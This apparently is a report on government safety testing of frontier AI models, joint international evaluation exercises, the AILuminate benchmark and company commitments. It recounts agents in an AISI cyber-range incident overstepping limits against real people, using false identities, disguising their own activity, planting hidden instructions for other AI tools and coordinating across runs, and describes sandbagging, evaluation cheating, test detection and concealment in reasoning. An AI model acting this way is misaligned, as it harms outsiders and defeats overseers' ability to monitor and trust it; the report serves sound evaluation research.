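In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, both in the style of "The Last Ones", by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

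The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It then found that in ten runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

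In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used false identities it had created to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to pick up.

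One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Because of this contact, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, and nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way from a fresh start. Nolan reported that OpenAI's researchers described something similar in their own tests, where agents left notes for one another in an internal software repository.

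AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert person.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task could not be solved within its limits. But agents also went beyond the task's scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone because it had assumed that models with alignment training would not need that instruction. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

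It is also uncertain whether the agents treated the targets as real in their reasoning. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the technical report as referring to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". An agent that mistakes the whole internet for part of an exercise has a different fault from one that knowingly deceives a stranger, though the stranger may suffer the same harm.

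AISI changed its test design in three ways. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default in these ranges. Monitoring will flag or block actions outside a test's scope while the test is running, whereas the old system detected them only afterwards. Testers must also check that each task can be solved by the intended route, and limit in advance what an agent could do if it strayed. AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR.

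These controls will make some tests less realistic. Real attackers use the open internet, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. AISI says it wants to preserve as much realism as possible.

### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

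OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The overview mentions external testing of jailbreaks but names no government tester and gives no government results.

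On 28 September the AI Security Institute published its own evaluation, which simulated the kind of attack that had gone wrong in July. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

The two findings can both be right. Most coding tasks offer little incentive to attack anyone, so a model can behave better on average and still do worse in the rare situations that do. OpenAI had added a caution on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical account of the model, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's test gave the public a specific example, which is a good argument for having a second tester with its own questions, but the example appeared 25 days after the launch.

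### Chinese models, tested without their makers

The US centre tests Chinese models mainly to see how far they trail American ones. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek was behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Cost and adoption have little to do with danger, but they fit the centre's job of assessing international competition.

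The centre, then called CAISI, next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The centre rated it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Digital Today reported that the centre had tested the model on nine benchmarks in five areas and placed it about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. In the centre's later reports, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the earlier scale was the same, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a three-in-four chance of solving a task that Kimi K2.5 had an even chance of solving.

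CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model lagged US models by less in hacking than in overall ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about equal at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A government that relied on the overall figure would overestimate by two months how long it had to prepare for the spread of hacking skills.

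Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. British and American testers published their joint assessment on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it. They could run only a few hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 (CAISI, 2026).

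Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. It was still far less reliable than the leading American models, but an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Better safeguards would have helped only for a while. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI (2026) points out that anyone running such a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards.

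### What cooperation adds

Without the company's help, testers of Kimi K3 could rank the model, check its safeguards and warn the public within a week. A cooperating company can give testers several other things.

British and American testers had early versions of Anthropic's classifiers before release, while the company could still redesign them. The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, however, is dated 22 days after the model's release, when copies were already in circulation.

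Access to American models without safeguards also helps in testing Chinese models. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that testers could compare Kimi K3 with the American models' full capabilities. If the American models had refused half the tasks, Kimi K3 would have seemed closer to the frontier than it was.

Information about a model's internal workings helps testers judge whether a low score is genuine. A model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published a trial of ten ways to detect this. One team trained several models, some of them to underperform, and another team tried to identify which ones were underperforming. Testers who could only send requests and read answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Methods that examined a model's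 internal workings were more promising. Further training on a single correct example brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Only the maker of a closed model can allow those last two methods. Asking the company questions is an easier form of access. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning and answered a checklist about how it had trained the model. This let METR reach firmer conclusions than test scores alone would have supported, but only by assuming that OpenAI's answers were accurate.

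Finally, a cooperating company can fix what the testers find. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent for all its users in a day. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair every copy.

Even with all this, the testers have no authority to stop a release.

### Why a score can mislead

Most of the problems with short tests make a model look less dangerous than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A criminal group or a foreign state can spend months on a model that government testers had for a few weeks. When a model fails a task in testing, the result therefore shows only that the testers could not get it to do the task in the time they had.

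Cheating inflates a model's score. A model cheats when it reaches the right answer by a route the testers did not intend, such as finding the solution somewhere instead of working it out. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had seen cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Testers have to read the record of what an agent did, because the score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

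Models can also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent identified the institute and one of its staff despite AISI's precautions. This matters most for tests of a model's conduct, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

Reading a model's reasoning used to be a partial remedy, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform in tests without being caught, it succeeded. OpenAI had no evidence that the model does this without being told to, but a government tester with a few weeks and less information than OpenAI would be unlikely to catch it if it did.

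Even a sound result applies only to the version tested. AISI's November 2025 study of misaligned behaviour used a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and customers may get a slightly different model. The two versions of Mythos Preview were about a month apart and produced noticeably different results. The American agreements allow further tests after release, but these help only if someone runs them each time a product changes substantially.

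Both government testers and AI developers make ordinary mistakes. In July, AISI's faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible. OpenAI set up a test of health questions wrongly and had to correct GPT-6 Astra's published scores 19 days after release. Outsiders can find such errors only in published results.

### More than forty evaluations, few of them public

The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a few of them. Since the two joint tests of 2024, every assessment of a named model on NIST's news list has been of a Chinese model. American hospitals and banks can therefore read more from their own government about the dangers of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 than about the dangers of the American models they are more likely to buy.

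There are reasonable grounds for this. The centre tests Chinese open-weight models without needing permission and owes their makers no confidentiality, while American companies might share less if they expected publication. Detailed results on weapons could also help an attacker. But these reasons don't explain why the centre can't publish a list of the models it has tested, with the dates and subjects covered. Such a list would show whether a company had submitted its most capable model or only a minor upgrade.

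Britain has published more about named American models, especially since April 2026. Before that, according to Raconteur, AISI had released only two detailed evaluations. Its reports now include a good deal about hacking, but readers still can't compare two named models on biological weapons.

Which results the institutes publish matters as well as how many. If they publish mainly dramatic results, or results the company is content to see in print, the public record will give a distorted picture of the unpublished ones, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

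### Measuring help to people

Nearly all these tests measure what a model can do by itself. For biological and chemical weapons, governments also need to know how much a model helps a person, which researchers call uplift. A model may answer expert questions well and still be of little use to a novice who can't do the laboratory work.

On 24 November 2026 the US centre published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft of practices for measuring the uplift from "super intelligence" (SI). The public can comment until 22 February 2027.

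In a typical uplift study, researchers divide people at random into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the AI model, and the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine. The difference between their success rates is the uplift.

Suppose 12 of 50 people succeed with the model and 8 of 50 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 8 percentage points, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or three times the measured one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

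Recruiting and supervising 800 people takes far longer than the 30 days of access in the White House scheme, and few of the tasks that matter most are safe for volunteers to carry out in full. Researchers can substitute harmless tasks, such as growing a safe microbe instead of a dangerous one, but then they have to argue that both tasks require similar enough skills.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found difficulties at every stage. The models change during a study. The comparison group's ordinary resources also improve, since search engines now include AI, and participants become more skilled at using AI. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems with recorded versions, so that a later team can repeat a study on a newer model without designing everything again.

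## Joint international exercises and shared benchmarks

Safety institutes have published three exercises in which several countries tested the same AI models together. The institutes ran them to find out whether testers in different countries would get the same results, not to decide whether a model was safe to release. The results often differed. In the first exercise, American and British testers gave one model scores nine points apart on the same reading test.

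In joint exercises, national institutes mainly examine the tests they use before a new model's release to assess the damage it could do. If two institutes score the same model differently, the cause may be a difference in prompts, translation or grading software, and neither can safely use the other's figure until they find the cause.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Languages | Test items | Disagreement between human and AI graders |
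|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, on one benchmark | Three public benchmarks | Not studied |
| Multilingual, early 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia ran their own checks | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Up to 18.9% |
| Agents: data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | Two unnamed models, one of them closed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | 15–41% |
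| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open-weight models | – | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Not studied |

The multilingual exercise also had a smaller hacking strand, which the UK led.

### The pilot: three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Both were already too easy to separate good models, but the institutes only wanted to practise working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

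| Benchmark | US | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy in percent | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (credit for partly correct answers) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

Two technical faults caused the gap on GSM8K. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, so a correct solution counts as wrong if a length limit cuts the reasoning short or the scoring program fails to find the answer. The three teams shared their code and logs, traced the gap to these faults and corrected it.

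The gap in SQuAD2.0 scores came from deliberate differences in how the testers prompted the model. British testers gave it basic instructions and no examples, while Singapore's testers added four examples to basic instructions. American testers gave no examples but asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions.

All three scores are valid, but they measure different things. The American score best shows what the model can do, which a government worried about misuse needs to know. But comparing it with a rival model's score under the British instructions would be unfair, because part of the difference would come from the testers' effort.

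The Americans also ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had given it worked examples only in English, so some of the gap may come from the test.

### How much is chance?

Two institutes with identical settings can still get different scores by chance. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on a large pool of similar tasks, and an institute tests it on 40 of them. The standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40, or about 8 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin is about 15 points either way. Two institutes using different sets of 40 tasks could report 42 percent and 58 percent without either making a mistake.

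Larger benchmarks reduce this problem. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 1 point. The pilot's original gap of 6.5 points could not have been due to chance.

The number of attempts also changes the score. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). An institute that averages single attempts would report 10 percent, while one that counts any success in ten would report 65 percent.

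That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, both methods give 10 percent. Testers therefore can't convert one kind of score into the other without results for each task. In the 2025 exercise on agents, two models were tested on a hacking benchmark of 79 tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks, and the other did so for 39.

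The 65 percent score is more relevant to a defender facing a patient attacker, and the 10 percent score to a company that wants an agent to do a job reliably.

### The multilingual exercise of early 2025

A model's safeguards may work in English and fail in another language, and few institutes have staff who can check more than a handful of languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network divided this work. Singapore led it, with the UK, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. The United States contributed only to the hacking strand.

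The testers used prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts from this set, though they translated only part of it for some languages. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. An AI model then graded the answers, and each institute's annotators checked the grades in the languages they knew.

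Vij and colleagues report that human graders found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, but do not reveal which model got which result. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

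Unexpectedly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. The best other language beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A country that assumed English was always the safest case would have missed this.

The AI grader's judgments differed from people's on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin answers. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5 percent or less. The disagreements most often occurred when a model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader counted the warning as sufficient. For example, when a user asked about DNA-testing a named person's hair, a model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what kind of hair sample would work.

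In Japanese, this disagreement is larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone could have reported a difference between English and Japanese that came mostly from the grader. Human grades are also imperfect, since most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

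Translation caused another problem, because a prompt can have a different meaning in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian annotators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so an answer that looked like a failure elsewhere could be harmless there. Translators can't fix this, so the institutes would have to agree on whose law applies or write separate prompts for each country.

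In the hacking strand, Japan compared results in Japanese and English on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, cited the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, its guidance on testing for weapons and hacking dangers in several languages. The guidance also acknowledged that researchers know less about how cultural blind spots affect these dangers.

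### The agent exercise of July 2025

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take actions as well as generate text. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's largest exercise up to then. All nine members other than the United States took part.

Singapore led tests of AI agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, covering leaks and fraud. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but hid a trap, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone.

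The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 percent. These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry it out. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed for these reasons.

Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts concluded that this was because the models were less able to follow the hidden instructions in Farsi, not because they were more careful. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that read only the pass rates would have concluded that the models were more careful in Farsi.

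Two AI graders disagreed with people more often than the grader in the multilingual exercise had, one on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

Small differences between languages are weak evidence here, because with 156 tasks a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The larger model passed 57.1 percent in English and 47.4 percent in Farsi. That difference of 9.7 points is within its margin of error, which is about 11 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The institutes also report different English pass rates for this model, 57.1 percent in Canada's analysis and 60 percent in France's.

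The UK led the hacking strand and ran tests alongside Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's part. The testers used two benchmarks, Cybench and the 79-task Intercode. One model succeeded in 10.5 percent of attempts on Cybench and 67.5 percent on Intercode, and the other in 8.2 and 56.5 percent. Scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models.

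The testers then changed one setting at a time:

- **Temperature**, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for only one of the two models. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model's Intercode score fell by about 39 percent. The report is inconsistent about which model this was. The detailed analysis names Model E, while the list of key findings names Model F.
- **A larger budget** of 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes.
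- **Removing a tool** had little effect on success overall, because the agents found ways around it, such as running Python from the command line.
- **More attempts** made the results steadier, but the benefit levelled off after about five.

These findings may not hold for newer models. Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens in April 2026, so a token budget that was large enough in 2025 could make a later model look much weaker than it is. Seah and colleagues recommend testing several budgets on a comparable model before choosing one.

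Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computer in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. Capable agents could have worked around many of these problems, but two institutes with different computers would still have reported different scores.

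### The network changes its name and its work

The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego and presented the change as a renewed focus on testing methods, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The reports on all three joint exercises had already treated their methods as more important than the models' scores.

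The kind of work the network published changed more. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no further joint exercises after the one on agents, in a search up to October 2026. Pairs of institutes have still worked together. For instance, Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes tests with Korea of whether agents leak sensitive data during customer service and office work.

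The whole network has turned to written guidance, publishing a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and a longer document after a meeting in Seoul in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses the problem the pilot exposed. It recommends that testers always grade answers by the same rules. Whether they should also give every model the same prompts depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

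The guidance covers several other causes of conflicting scores. Companies that host the same open-weight model may run it in different ways, sometimes reducing its abilities, so testers should record which host they used. They should report the uncertainty in their results and check automated graders against human graders. They should also use separate tasks for improving prompts and for the final score, or they may tune the prompts to the test.

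That last rule makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. The network suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of tasks for the final score. For a benchmark of 40 tasks, that is about ten tasks, and a score of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and testers with small benchmarks would do better to improve their prompts on a different set of tasks.

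The document leaves out much of what national testers do before a release. It covers automated tests of ability, but not attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to agents. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two countries could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

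The United States remains a member and has a good deal of influence over methods. The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the agent exercise used its version of Cybench, although the centre did not take part. The network's guidance builds on a NIST document on automated testing. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* also makes clear that the American side would use the network to promote US interests.

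Those interests may sometimes conflict with the network's scientific aims, but they don't have to. American companies would benefit if ten governments accepted one way of testing, and so would smaller countries that can't afford to develop their own.

### AILuminate, a benchmark built by industry

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and researchers, is best known for MLPerf, a set of tests that compare the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released version 1.0 of AILuminate, which compares how often chatbots give harmful answers. It has 12 hazard categories:

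- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- weapons of mass destruction
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- privacy, defamation and intellectual property
- sexual content
- unqualified specialist advice, for example on medicine or law

The benchmark has about 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official grades, so that companies can't train their models on those prompts.

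AI models evaluate the answers, and four of the five final grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system made up of smaller open-weight models. If the reference system gives harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts, a chatbot is graded "Very Good" if its own rate is below 1 percent, "Good" from 1 to 3 percent, "Fair" from 3 to 6 percent, and "Poor" above 6 percent. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed standard of fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000.

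Buyers can easily understand a relative grade, but "Good" means only that a chatbot is about as safe as the reference system. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system, the same chatbot could get a lower grade.

The top grade also requires a very accurate grader. To earn "Excellent", a system must give fewer than 12 harmful answers to 12,000 hidden prompts. A grader that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200 would add about 60 to that count. The disagreements in the multilingual exercise suggest that such accuracy would be particularly hard to achieve in languages other than English.

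MLCommons has looked for partners to help develop its AI safety benchmark, which added French in version 1.1 in February 2025. It worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese-language trial and announced a partnership with the Indian industry association NASSCOM in May 2025. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a separate jailbreak benchmark.

Governments have already used 400 AILuminate prompts in the multilingual exercise, 100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crimes and non-violent crimes. The institutes then put their test sets online so that others could repeat the work. Developers can now train on those prompts, which makes them less useful for future grading. NIST has chosen to keep its newer grading platform more secret, and Kelley describes the platform's data as exclusive.

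AILuminate can't replace a national test of dangerous abilities. It measures whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a written request, but not whether that answer would help someone make a weapon, or whether an agent could take over a company's network. A model that refuses nearly everything could get an excellent grade and still be very capable if someone removed its safeguards.

### National tests and international comparison side by side

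| | National test before release | Joint exercise or shared benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out what harm a new model could do and whether its safeguards hold | To improve testing methods or compare models |
| Access | The company supplies the model, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Testers download the model or use it much as customers do |
| Secrecy | Test questions and many results stay secret, and some are classified | Methods and results are mostly public, though AILuminate hides its official prompts and the agent exercise hid the models' names |
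| Timing | In the days or weeks before launch | Usually months after launch |
| Choice of models | The newest models of companies that agree to take part | Models that every participant can obtain |
| Repeatability | Low, because outsiders have neither the same version nor the questions | High if the model and prompts are public, and lower otherwise |
| Use of results | The company can fix faults or delay the launch, and the government can prepare | Testers improve their methods, and buyers can compare products |

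A government that confuses the two kinds of test might treat a good AILuminate grade as clearance for release, and could then miss a model's hacking ability. It might also rank companies by their national test results, which could reward the company whose model was tested least thoroughly.

### Why the exercises use open or released models

Open-weight models are easy to share. When ten members test a closed, unreleased model, its developer has to trust the staff and computers of all ten, and could lose a lead over its rivals through one leak. Some members might also want to publish what others had agreed to keep secret. An open-weight model avoids negotiations over access and secrecy, and its developer can't change or withdraw the copies testers have downloaded.

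Fixed copies of an open-weight model also help testers find out why their results differ. If two institutes send the same question to a closed model a week apart, the company may have updated the model in between. With identical copies, they can rule this out and check their own prompts and programs.

Outsiders can't always repeat the joint exercises exactly. Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested. Vij and colleagues name theirs, including Mistral Large, but describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters. The open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion, so a reader can't be sure which model to download.

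The main drawback of using open-weight models in these exercises is that the models are old. Llama 3.1 405B had been public for about three months when the pilot began, and stronger closed models were already on sale. Lessons about translation and grading will probably last longer than lessons about token budgets, which depend heavily on how capable a model is. The network could reduce this problem by repeating some of its experiments on each new generation of open-weight models.

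### Could one country rely on another's test?

Governments already rely on each other's inspections in other fields. Since 2019, for example, American and EU regulators have generally accepted each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines. This arrangement, which trade lawyers call mutual recognition, saves inspectors from visiting the same factory twice, so they can visit more factories.

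Efficiency is a strong argument for testing AI models jointly. Few people can design a good test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and most countries will never employ enough of them. Companies would also prefer one thorough test to ten similar ones, particularly if each government wants a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, because each extra copy could be stolen.

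Countries could also specialise. Canada could test a model in Farsi, Kenya could test it in Kiswahili, and Britain could test how well the model can hack. Many software flaws are the same everywhere, so if careful testing in Britain shows that a model can take over a company network, Canada should be worried too.

The medicines agreement worked because both sides had detailed rules for factories and spent years checking each other's inspectors. AI has no comparable rules. The British and American institutes don't pass or fail models, so another country would receive measurements to interpret for itself rather than a verdict it could recognise.

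The exercises also give reasons to be cautious about the measurements. Three expert teams got different scores on a simple maths test until they compared their code. A foreign government that received only the final score would not know that a length limit had cut off some of the answers. European law may make it even harder to rely on secret tests, because the EU's code of practice calls for reproducible evaluations of the most capable models.

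Most institutes would also struggle to check a partner's work. Adan and colleagues examined every member's published role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. The records show no case of Canada or Kenya running a model. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The documents don't show whether the two countries chose these roles, and an institute may have done work that nobody recorded. Still, a country that has only translated prompts and graded answers has little practice finding faults in someone else's test.

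Politics is another obstacle. The government best placed to test a model is often the developer's own, which may want the company to succeed abroad. When the White House interrupted British access to new American models in September 2026, any country that relied on Britain's tests would have lost information about those models too, despite having no part in the dispute.

Full mutual recognition is therefore premature, but countries could share more of the evidence behind their tests. A testing institute could give trusted partners its logs, settings and results for each task along with the overall score. Even without access to the model, the partners could then look for cut-off answers, broken tasks and cheating. Rerunning a small sample would be a weaker check. If a partner repeated 40 tasks from a test of 400, chance could produce a gap of about 16 points between the two scores, so the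 rerun would reveal only large errors.

Countries also have more reason to rely on some of each other's findings than on others. If British testers watch a model break into a simulated network, other countries can conclude that it has that ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. No country should assume that safeguards tested in English will hold in its own language.

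## Whether companies and governments kept to the voluntary arrangements

As far as outsiders can check, the leading AI companies have kept many of their promises about safety testing. The main complaints are that they released some models before government testers had seen them or before publishing their own safety findings. In 2026 the American government changed its conduct more than the companies changed theirs. It reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing evaluations, kept its new review framework private and brought the centre's staff closer to the White House.

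### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for conduct a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent.

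The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. A zero doesn't show that a company's security was poor, because under this rubric a company that keeps strong defences secret scores the same as one that has none. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, since the details could help thieves.

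The overall average is also hard to interpret because the signatories are so different. Palantir and Adobe signed the same text as OpenAI, but neither is a leading developer of frontier models, so a promise to test for biological risks means much less for them.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is each company's promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in 2025, ten of them among the 16 original signatories. Some companies were late, including xAI, which had only a draft in February and published a final version that August.

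Besides publishing a framework, the companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which model abilities would make it pause development.

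Those scores are a harsh measure of whether companies kept their word, because nobody at Seoul promised to meet all 65 criteria. A company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 percent. The missing thresholds are a more serious failing, since the companies had promised something close to them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or D-minus. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

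The index includes Chinese companies that made few of these promises, so a low grade can mean that a company promised little rather than that it broke its promises. The grades also depend on the panel's judgement and on indicators chosen by an organisation with strong views. They are more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether any one company is safe.

All these studies depend mainly on what companies choose to publish, which is a particular problem for government testing. Suppose one company gives the British institute a new model for six weeks and says nothing, while another gives access for two days and writes a long article about it. The second company would probably score higher. The scorers can't correct for this, because neither the British nor the American government publishes a full list of the models it has tested or how long it had them.

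### Disputes over early access

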